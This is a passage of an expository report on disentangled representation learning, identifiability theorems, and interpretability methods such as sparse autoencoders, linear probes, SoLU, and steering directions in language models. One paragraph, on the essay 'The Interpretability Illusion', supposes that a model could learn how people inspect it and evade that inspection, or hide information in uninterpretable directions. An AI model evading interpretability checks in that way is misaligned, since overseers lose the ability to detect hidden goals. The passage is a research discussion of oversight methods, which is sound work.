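x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

Suppose we use the sum and difference r₁ = z₁ + z₂ and r₂ = z₁ − z₂ instead. For the decoder to be additive in these coordinates as well, the following mixed derivative has to be zero everywhere:

∂²x/∂r₁∂r₂ = (f₁″(z₁) − f₂″(z₂))/4.

It is zero if f₁ and f₂ are linear, but not for most nonlinear functions. Nonlinearity, which was the obstacle in ICA, therefore helps to exclude the mixed code here. The objects must not hide one another, because then the picture is no longer a sum. Additivity also does not separate an object's position from its size, because the effect of moving a disc depends on its size.

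Brady and colleagues (2025) relaxed this requirement with a principle called interaction asymmetry. Objects may interact, as long as properties of the same object interact in more complex ways than properties of different objects do. Additive decoders are a special case. The guarantee again applies to groups of coordinates, one per object, rather than to individual factors.

One can also restrict the code. In latent quantization, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2023, each coordinate can take only a few learned values, and a strong penalty keeps the network's weights small. A decoder with so little freedom should do best if each value means the same thing in every combination. The method improved disentanglement on standard benchmarks, but it finds the true factors only if they are also the easiest for the decoder to use, which is not guaranteed.

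### What happens when factors are correlated?

If the factors are correlated, unsupervised methods that assume independence can favour an entangled code. For example, suppose height and foot length are jointly normal, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are independent, so a penalty on total correlation favours a code that uses the sum and difference as coordinates over one that uses height and foot length.

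Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If the true factors are dependent but the model's prior treats its coordinates as independent, a disentangled model cannot match the data distribution exactly. For example, if height and foot size are correlated, it would generate too many tall people with tiny feet. An entangled model can therefore fit correlated data better than a disentangled one, whereas the earlier theorem, which covers independent factors, showed only that it can fit equally well.

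To see how much this matters in practice, they trained 4,260 networks on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D in which they had correlated pairs of factors. The unsupervised part of the study used the same six VAE methods as the 12,000-model study. In one version of 3D Shapes, they correlated object size with viewing angle and measured how entangled the two were in the code.

| Correlation in the data | Size and viewing angle | Median of the other pairs |
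|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When the correlation was strong, one coordinate typically followed the main trend, in which size and angle change together, and another captured deviations from it. These are essentially the sum and difference again. The effect was smaller on the other datasets (on dSprites, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17). Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, could miss the problem.

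The networks still encoded the factors, though. One of them could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and it placed them where a straight-line extension of its code would put them. A little supervision was therefore enough to remove most of the entanglement. A linear regression on the two entangled coordinates, using 100 labelled pictures, reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15.

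Training on pairs worked even better. Träuble and colleagues used pairs that differed in only one factor, while preserving the overall correlation. If size changed, for example, its new value still had to be plausible for the viewing angle, so the change was often very small. Even so, the networks often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation.

Experiments on language models provide similar evidence. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled the correlation between particular concepts, such as positive sentiment and science. They then tried to recover the concepts from the activations of two language models. Linear classifiers trained with labels did best overall, but their results got worse once the correlation exceeded 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders,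 which learn from the differences between pairs of inputs, performed consistently even when the correlation was complete, as their theory predicts. They were among the best unsupervised methods, but none of those methods came close to perfect recovery.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

On real data, researchers can rarely confirm these assumptions, because most of them concern factors that nobody observes. They can sometimes refute one. If there are many more sessions than the theorem needs and no code has independent components in all of them, the factors were dependent in at least one session. A good fit is much weaker evidence, because if the sum and difference of two factors happen to be independent in every session, time-contrastive learning will return the sum and difference instead of the factors, with no sign of a problem in the fit.

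The assumptions about pairs have a similar problem. Ada-GVAE's rule for counting the changed factors is always correct if the encoder is already disentangled, but the rule is supposed to help disentangle it. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that real data may not satisfy their theorem's assumptions, and left tests on real data with unobserved factors to future work.

Other knowledge about the system can sometimes provide a partial check. Khemakhem and colleagues used iVAE and time-contrastive learning to infer from brain scans which regions around the hippocampus influence one another, and compared the results with known anatomy. Both methods produced some direct links that the anatomy does not allow. Indirect influence through other regions could explain both of iVAE's errors, but not those of time-contrastive learning. This favours iVAE, but the comparison tests the links between regions,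 not whether the recovered sources are the true ones.

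## Why did effort move from training objectives to trained networks?

The guarantees in the previous section depend on designing the model, the training or the data around the factors. By 2025, interpretability researchers mostly took networks already trained for another purpose, such as predicting text, and looked for separate concepts inside them. Some of them published their reasons, and other possible reasons are inferences from what the older methods achieved and what they required.

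### How far did effort move?

The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two main approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. The most popular unsupervised tools for this are sparse autoencoders and related methods, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept that people already have and look for it in the network, mostly with probes, which are small classifiers trained with labels. Researchers normally apply both approaches to networks that have already been trained. The review presents training for interpretability as a possible improvement rather than current practice.

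This is good evidence about which methods dominate interpretability, but weaker evidence that researchers changed their minds. According to Sharkey and colleagues, early interpretability research often used models that were readable by design, such as decision trees. As networks grew, researchers turned to explaining individual decisions. Others, inspired by the image classifier Inception and the language model GPT-3, studied how a network solves a whole class of problems. None of these lines of work began with the VAE. Some of the apparent shift may therefore be a new community growing rather than researchers leaving an old one.

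Researchers were still publishing new VAE objectives in 2026, and were using causal representation learning to study gene activity. According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers in disentanglement and causal representation learning try to learn a good representation from scratch, whereas interpretability researchers try to simplify a large network that already exists. Mueller and colleagues also used scores from the older fields, including DCI, in their own experiments on language models.

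### Did disentangled codes make learning faster?

The 12,000-model study found no reliable link between disentanglement and learning from few examples, but it only tested how well a classifier could predict single factors. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used a harder task, modelled on the picture puzzles in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last picture missing. In every row, one to three factors stay constant (for example, the objects might all have the same colour), and the network must choose which of six candidate pictures completes the last row.

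They trained 360 encoders on modified versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes, using six variants of the VAE, six penalty strengths and five seeds. For each encoder, they then trained ten networks to solve the puzzles from its codes, 3,600 in total.

Early in training, encoders with higher BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores led to clearly better accuracy. MIG and SAP, which mostly measure whether each factor has a single coordinate, predicted accuracy less well. By 100,000 training steps, the link between disentanglement and accuracy had largely disappeared, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted accuracy better. Van Steenkiste and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since a network with enough examples can learn to use an entangled code.

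The benefit is real, but "few examples" here means up to 640,000 puzzles, because the early period lasted 20,000 steps and each step used 32 new puzzles. Locatello and colleagues later repeated the test on 3D Shapes with Ada-GVAE, the method that learns from pairs of images, and again found a benefit only when examples were scarce.

### Did they help with new combinations?

Besides speed, many researchers had hoped that disentanglement would help networks handle new combinations of familiar features. If shape and position have separate coordinates, a network that has seen squares on the left and hearts on the right should be able to handle a square on the right. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed images from the training data and tested whether VAEs could reconstruct them. They used three tests of increasing difficulty on dSprites.

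- They removed ellipses of certain sizes and rotations from the bottom-right corner, which is one of 243 coarse combinations of the five factors.
- They removed every square on the right-hand side, but kept other shapes there and squares elsewhere.
- They removed everything on the right-hand side.

Plain VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs all passed the first test and failed the other two, no matter how disentangled their codes were. When asked for a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

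In their most informative comparison, Montero and colleagues used no encoder. They gave a decoder the true factors, which are perfectly disentangled by definition, and it still could not draw the combinations missing from its training data. This makes sense because the decoder had never received the code for a square on the right, and giving shape and position separate coordinates does not force the decoder to process them separately.

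They also tried a task that requires recombination. The network received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. In the easiest test, this produced highly disentangled codes (0.96 out of 1 on a DCI-based score) without any extra penalty, and the error on the missing images was low. In the harder tests, the codes were still fairly disentangled, at 0.71 and 0.82, but the error was much higher on the missing images than on the training images: 346 versus 50 in the second test, and about 19,000 versus 32 in the third.

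These experiments tested whether networks could draw new combinations. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks could recognise them. They trained over 2,000 models, covering 17 approaches, to predict the factors in an image. For the disentanglement methods, they first trained the encoder and then a small supervised network on its codes. The table gives R² as a percentage, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing a factor's average. In the columns for new combinations, the models had seen each factor value in training, but not those values together.

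| Model | MPI3D, random test images | MPI3D, new combinations | dSprites, new combinations | 3D Shapes, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 79.4 | −6.2 | 0.1 | 99.6 |
| Ada-GVAE | 64.5 | −3.3 | −1.4 | 99.4 |
| SlowVAE | 89.0 | −16.6 | 20.7 | 97.2 |
| PCL | 95.8 | 10.7 | 27.1 | 93.6 |
| Supervised convolutional network | 99.8 | 34.7 | 33.1 | 100.0 |
| Supervised DenseNet | 100.0 | 44.0 | 65.4 | 99.3 |

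On MPI3D, a dataset of images of a real robotic arm, every method did much worse on new combinations. The disentanglement methods, including those with identifiability guarantees, did worse than these two ordinary supervised networks. Schott and colleagues point out that such guarantees cover only the training distribution. 3D Shapes was easy for every method, probably because its objects, walls and floors stay in roughly the same place, so a network can read a colour from a fixed spot.

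Disentanglement was still relevant, however. Among the disentanglement methods, the DCI score correlated with accuracy at 0.63, although the strength of the link varied between datasets and tests. When Schott and colleagues replaced the learned codes with the true factors, the small supervised network generalised almost perfectly.

This result need not conflict with that of Montero and colleagues, because the two tasks are very different. Given the true factors, Schott's network only has to copy numbers, whereas Montero's decoder has to turn them into a picture. Even a perfect code for unseen combinations is not enough for drawing. It would be enough for recognition, but the trained encoders do not produce one.

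Later work has not settled how disentanglement relates to compositional generalization. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports that classifiers trained on VAE codes often did no better than guessing on new combinations of shape and size. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, asked whether the encoder or the decoder caused such failures. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) suggests that the cause may be representing each factor with a single number instead of a vector. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) still describes the relationship as debated, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls it unclear.

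### What did disentangling cost?

The first problem was that a heavier penalty made the models' images blurrier. In experiments by Montero and colleagues, β-VAEs with the penalty weight β set to 12 often turned small ellipses into circles. Models with β above 1 could not learn to redraw one image with a factor taken from another.

The methods were also not fully unsupervised in practice, because the scores used to compare them require the true factors. Schott and colleagues chose settings for their disentanglement methods using DCI scores, which require labels. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but impossible for someone who has only unlabelled photographs.

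The standard datasets were also small and artificial. To get more natural factors, Schott and colleagues had to generate their own dataset of faces. They took 1,000 random faces from an existing image generator and varied smiling, age and blondness in six steps each, giving 216,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) warns that generalisation will probably be even harder on medical images than on dSprites and 3D Shapes.

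Meanwhile, the most capable systems came from training large networks on broad collections of text and images. This probably made disentangling objectives less attractive, though this is my inference. Nobody can list the factors behind a large part of the internet, so nobody could score a disentangled language model the way the field scored VAEs. General-purpose training also offered another way to learn new tasks from few examples, which was the best-supported benefit of disentanglement. But it did not always improve generalization. In tests by Schott and colleagues, pretraining a ResNet-50 image classifier on a large photo collection raised its MPI3D score for values outside the training range from 22.0 to 54.1, but its score on new combinations fell from 26.3 to 23.8.

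### Finding directions in image generators

For image editing, researchers did document a reason for the change. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) observed that models trained for editing produced images of much lower resolution and quality than ordinary generative adversarial networks (GANs). They therefore left a good generator unchanged and looked for ways to control it. Their method, InterFaceGAN, uses labels to find an editing direction.

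1. Draw many random codes z and generate a face from each.
2. Score each face for an attribute, such as whether it wears glasses.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the code. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector n perpendicular to that surface is the editing direction.
4. Edit a face by replacing z with z + αn, where α sets the strength and sign of the change.

On faces whose attributes were clear, the classifiers were over 95% accurate for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. On all 480,000 random faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. The researchers also labelled 4,000 flawed face images by hand and used the same method to find a direction that removed some of the flaws.

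An edit can also change something else, because in the generated faces, as in real ones, older people are more likely to wear glasses. Suppose the direction for age is n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for glasses is n₂ = (0, 1). One step along n₁ also moves the face 0.6 units towards glasses. Shen and colleagues remove the overlap by using

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂ = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0).

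A step in this new direction leaves the glasses score unchanged, but it ages the face by 0.64 units instead of 1, so the same amount of aging needs a larger α. If an edit moves the face more than about five units from the boundary, the result no longer looks like the same person.

Shen and colleagues concluded that GANs learn a representation that is disentangled "after linear transformations". In this report's terms, the attributes are approximately linearly decodable but not aligned with the axes, like position and size in the mixed code. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), an extended version of the paper, uses the same approach.

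GANSpace (Härkönen et al., 2020) finds directions without labels. It generates many random codes, records the activations they produce at an early stage of the generator, and applies principal component analysis to these activations. The directions with the most variance become candidate controls. Applying the analysis to the codes themselves would not work, because they follow a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. Users can add a direction straight to the activations in StyleGAN, while in BigGAN a regression first translates it into a direction in the original codes.

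A person must still look at what each direction does and name it, so labeling has not quite disappeared. A direction with large variance may also have more than one meaning. Härkönen and colleagues often got cleaner edits by applying a direction to only some of the generator's layers, which they chose by looking at the results. Still, both methods gave people control over high-quality images without retraining the generator, something disentangling VAEs had struggled to offer.

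### Building separation into language models

Language-model researchers also tried to train for separation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, describe one attempt in *Softmax Linear Units*. Many neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and the team suspected superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Their intuition was that preventing this during training would be easier than undoing it afterwards.

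They changed the function that a layer applies to its neurons to

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns the layer's values into positive weights that add up to one, with much more weight on the largest values. A concept that strongly activates one neuron survives almost unchanged, since (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at roughly (4, 0, 0, 0). A concept spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The network therefore has a reason to give each concept its own neuron.

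This alone made neurons easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's output, removed the loss in performance. Evaluators then spent one or two minutes on each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which kind of model each came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

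More seriously, if SoLU shrinks a concept that is spread over many neurons, normalisation can enlarge it again, so the network can keep using concepts that are hard to see in the neurons. Elhage and colleagues examined about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations included many more unrelated examples. One researcher did this check informally and without blinding, but the result fits the fact that performance recovered only once normalisation could enlarge such concepts again. The team later became more pessimistic about its measure of interpretability, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active.

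These difficulties are another documented reason for the shift. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reports that counterexamples persuaded Anthropic researchers that sparse architectures were not enough to stop neurons from mixing concepts, so they used a sparse autoencoder instead. There was also a commercial reason. Elhage and colleagues thought it would be hard to persuade companies to spend millions of dollars more on a model that was much easier to interpret but performed no better.

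In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead of the activations. They trained language models in which most weights were exactly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text in Python code. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model with similar overall performance, and was often simple enough to follow step by step.

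But for a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero reduced capability. Larger models improved the trade-off, although the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimated that their models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

### Should interpretability still be trained in?

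Some people favour building human-meaningful structure into a network during training, despite the drawbacks. *The Interpretability Illusion* recommends this for people who need to check a model for hidden goals, because the theorem of Locatello and colleagues implies that data alone does not guarantee such structure. The essay also argues that methods applied after training leave part of the network unexplained, can give plausible but wrong explanations, and might fail if a model learns how people will inspect it and evades them. It proposes training a sparse autoencoder together with the model and penalising any activations that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct.

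The theorem supports only part of this argument. It shows that something besides unlabelled data must determine the factors, but not that this must happen during training. The proposed penalty would make it harder for a model to hide information as SoLU allowed, because it applies to everything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. However, a model could keep the penalty low by using directions that people can't interpret, and the essay does not test the idea.

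Sharkey and colleagues give a more practical reason to train models that are easy to decompose. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute because each layer needs its own, often with more parameters than the layer itself. A model that was already easy to decompose could avoid that computation. They acknowledge that many attempts to train for interpretable activations have hurt performance without eliminating superposition. One compromise they mention is to fine-tune an existing model for interpretability, which avoids training from scratch.

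## Why can concepts be read linearly from ordinary trained networks?

Concepts are far easier to find in a trained network if each one varies along a straight line in the network's activations. Ordinary training does not explicitly reward this arrangement, but the face generators in the previous section had it for attributes such as age and smiling, and researchers had noticed it in word vectors several years earlier.

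### From word vectors to language models

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues examined the vectors that a small language model had learned for individual words. The step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so that

v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(queen).

This suggests that gender has its own direction, although nobody had labelled any word by gender. The pattern is less general than the famous example implies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, completed 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

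In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear probe on the activations of every layer of image classifiers, leaving the networks unchanged. Probes on deeper layers distinguished the image classes better, much as DiCarlo and Cox had proposed for the visual system. This is partly because each network's own final step is a linear classifier for the same classes.

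Concepts that training never labelled provide stronger evidence. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes linear probes that recover places and dates, and others that distinguish true statements from false ones. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activations for a picture containing both. Ten more examples showed the same additivity in the activations but not in the raw pixels.

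Whether a probe succeeds can depend on how the concept is described. Lee and colleagues recount work from 2023 by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When the same pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%.

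Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and found that many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

### Computing a direction

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and we want to find its direction for the sentiment of a film review. The first activation is h₁ = s + t + e, where s is the sentiment (+1 or −1), t depends on the film's subject, and e is noise. The second is h₂ = t. The variables t and e are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and half of the reviews are positive.

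The simplest method is difference in means. We average the activations of the positive reviews, which gives (1, 0), and subtract the average for the negative ones, (−1, 0). The direction is (2, 0).

A logistic probe instead looks for weights w and a constant b in

P(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Gradient descent adjusts w and b until the probe gives the correct labels the highest possible probability. With enough reviews it arrives at w = (2, −2) and b = 0. The probe uses h₂, which contains no information about sentiment by itself, because subtracting it from h₁ cancels the effect of the subject. When two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, the probe's weights are Σ⁻¹ times the difference in means. In this case,

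Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

The two methods classify a review with activations (1.5, 2) differently. The difference in means uses only h₁, which is above zero, so it classifies the review as positive. The probe computes 2 × 1.5 − 2 × 2 = −1, which gives the review a 27% chance of being positive. Over many reviews, the probe is right 84% of the time and the difference in means is right 76% of the time.

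However, the difference in means is better for changing the sentiment. Adding (2, 0) turns an average negative review into an average positive one without changing its subject, whereas adding the probe's weights also shifts h₂. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general reason in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we rewrite all activations as h′ = Ah, a difference in means v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. The two are therefore different kinds of object, even though software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length.

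In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim and colleagues (2018) went from reading a concept to testing its influence on a network's predictions. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), can measure, for example, how much stripes affect a network's recognition of zebras.

1. Record a layer's activations for pictures of stripes and for random pictures.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary.
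3. For each picture of a zebra, calculate whether a small step along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra".
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

Repeating this with other random pictures shows whether the result could be due to chance. But TCAV uses a direction found for reading to make changes. In the review example, a step along the probe's weights would also alter the subject, so the final score could change because of the subject instead of the sentiment.

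### What an accurate probe does not prove

A probe may learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives every word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. These labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 93% on the control task would have a selectivity of only 4 points.

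They found that popular probes for ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective. Probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. Someone who compared only accuracy could therefore choose the wrong layer. This is one reason to keep probes linear, since a simple probe has less capacity to learn the task by itself.

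Control tasks do not detect labels that are correlated with something else. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could partly be detecting gender. The same can happen with the reviews. Suppose t averages 0.5 among positive reviews and −0.5 among negative ones. The difference in means becomes (3, 1) and the probe's weights become (2, −1), so the subject now counts as evidence of sentiment in both. Mueller and colleagues found a similar weakness when they deliberately correlated concepts in sentences.

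Even a perfectly accurate probe does not show that the network uses the concept. If the next layer of our small network took only h₂ as its input, sentiment could not affect the output, but the probe would still be 84% accurate. Testing whether the network uses a concept requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers often treat evidence that a network has formed a linear representation as evidence that it uses that representation.

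### Equal predictions force a linear relationship

Language models and most classifiers end with the same calculation. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), has a vector g(y) for every possible output y, and computes

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out how far these probabilities determine f.

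Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), use vectors with M dimensions and always give the same probabilities.

1. For any two outputs a and b, divide p(a|x) by p(b|x). The sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).
2. Do this for M pairs of outputs. Put the differences from the two models into the columns of matrices L′ and L. The M equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
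3. If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

Because A does not depend on x, the same invertible linear map connects the two representations for every input. The diversity condition requires L and L′ to be invertible. This takes at least M + 1 outputs, where M is the number of dimensions, and the differences between the output vectors must span all M dimensions. A classifier with ten classes and a hundred dimensions has too few outputs, but the language model LLaMA-2 7B has enough, with 32,000 tokens for 4,096 dimensions.

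Linear readouts still work despite this ambiguity, because a probe's weights can be converted with A as described above. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a related "all-or-none" theorem that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

The axes remain undetermined, because we could replace the separate code for the disc's position and size with the mixed one, adjust g to match, and leave every prediction unchanged. This is still much less ambiguity than in unsupervised learning, where unlabelled data cannot even rule out a code that twists straight lines into spirals. There is less ambiguity here because we know the outputs and require the last step to be a dot product.

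Roeder and colleagues compared trained models to see whether they came close to this ideal. Two small networks trained on the same 18-class problem were almost exactly linearly related. On photographs, networks became more similar as the amount of data and the network size increased. The researchers also ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of the language model GPT-2 and found that the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier ones. The theorem does not strictly cover this comparison, because the four models differ in width and do not make identical predictions.

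### When do concepts themselves become linear?

The theorem relates models to each other but not to the true factors behind the data. If one model encodes size along a spiral, every equivalent model does too. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) connects the representation to the true factors by making assumptions about the data. It assumes that each class c has a centre v_c on a sphere, that the factors z of its examples are scattered around that centre with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), and that an invertible function turns z into an image.

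If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of class a against class b as

κ(v_a − v_b)·z.

A perfectly trained classifier must give the same log-odds, which it computes as (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). Equating the two expressions gives the equation from step 1, with the true factors in place of the second model. So f(x) is an invertible linear function of z, provided that f(x) and z have the same number of dimensions and there are enough classes, spread out widely enough.

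The assumption about scatter is demanding because it allows classes to differ only in where their centres lie. The factors remain linearly mixed, as they do in iVAE when only the means of Gaussian factors shift. In experiments by Reizinger and colleagues, simple classification tasks on standard disentanglement datasets produced codes that were linearly related to the factors. The true factors of ordinary photographs are unknown, so there the experiments could show only that linear decoders predicted human annotations such as object size.

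For language models, Park and colleagues start from pairs of words that differ in one concept. Suppose the differences g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man) and so on all point in the same direction u. Then

log [p(queen|x) / p(king|x)] = f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = α f(x)·u

for some positive number α. A weighted sum of the activations therefore gives the log-odds between the two words, so a shared direction among words guarantees that a linear probe can work. Park and colleagues also proved that, under matching conditions on f, adding a suitable vector to f(x) changes the odds for this concept but not for concepts that can vary independently of it.

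They checked 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, including plurals, capital cities and French-to-Spanish translation. In all but one, the relation between a thing and its parts, the word pairs shared a direction much more than random pairs did. They calculated steering vectors by multiplying u by the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors, much as Σ⁻¹ converts a difference in means into a probe. Adding the vector for gender to the activations for "Long live the" made "queen" a more likely next word than "king".

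Park and colleagues also reported that unrelated concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, but this result is harder to interpret. Because of the ambiguity in A, training does not determine the angles between directions, so Park and colleagues had to choose how to measure them. The essay *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* challenges their geometric conclusions, and Lee and colleagues note that random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.016.

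*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations for why word pairs share a direction. Both are based on a model in which every token corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next token refers to royalty but leaves its gender open.

The first explanation applies when the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, which is true if the concepts are independent. Each such context x then has the same dot product with g(queen) − g(king) as with g(woman) − g(man), so the two differences are equal except in directions orthogonal to all of these contexts.

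The second explanation concerns contexts that do settle gender and so make some words impossible. A softmax can bring a probability close to zero only when the differences between dot products are very large. Jiang and colleagues proved, for a simplified part of the training problem, that gradient descent then stretches the vector differences for all pairs along the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between these vector differences was at least 0.97, even though the concepts depended on one another in random ways. In LLaMA-2, the directions for contexts and for words were less closely aligned, but the alignment was still stronger for matching concepts than for others.

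*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result about a different quantity. It shows that if the text almost determines its underlying concepts, f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those concepts. The result also requires the diversity condition and a limit on how much the concepts vary between tokens. Liu, Gao and colleagues add that many ways of unmixing f(x) fit equally well without a further assumption, such as sparsity.

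All these language-model results concern the last layer, where the dot product is. In experiments, probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. For example, one study that Lee and colleagues cite tested six concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, in a 28-layer model and got the best results at layer 15. Nobody has a proven explanation for this. I think the theorems are best read as showing that linear concepts are a natural outcome of this kind of training, not as justifying linear methods at an arbitrary layer.

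### Circles and curved surfaces

Some concepts need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles in calculations, for instance to find which day comes a given number of days after another.

If we number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6, an ideal circle puts day k at

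(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

No single direction can represent the day, because any weighted sum of the two coordinates rises and falls once around the circle. Moving forward in the week means rotating around the circle rather than adding a fixed vector. For example, the arrows from Monday to Wednesday and from Wednesday to Friday both represent "two days later" and have the same length, but they point 103 degrees apart.

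Yet linear probes could identify every day on this circle perfectly. The first coordinate is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday, and probes with different weights can pick out the other days in the same way. Someone who finds seven accurate probes might therefore conclude that the network has seven separate concepts, when it has one concept represented in a plane.

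Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for age, temperature, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. The researchers moved activations gradually between the average positions of neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. They propose that an activation is a sum of points from several such curves or surfaces,

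x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + ⋯,

where mᵢ is a position on the i-th one. If every surface is a straight ray, this reduces to a sum of concept directions. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that calling these shapes manifolds, the mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, is "partly hope".

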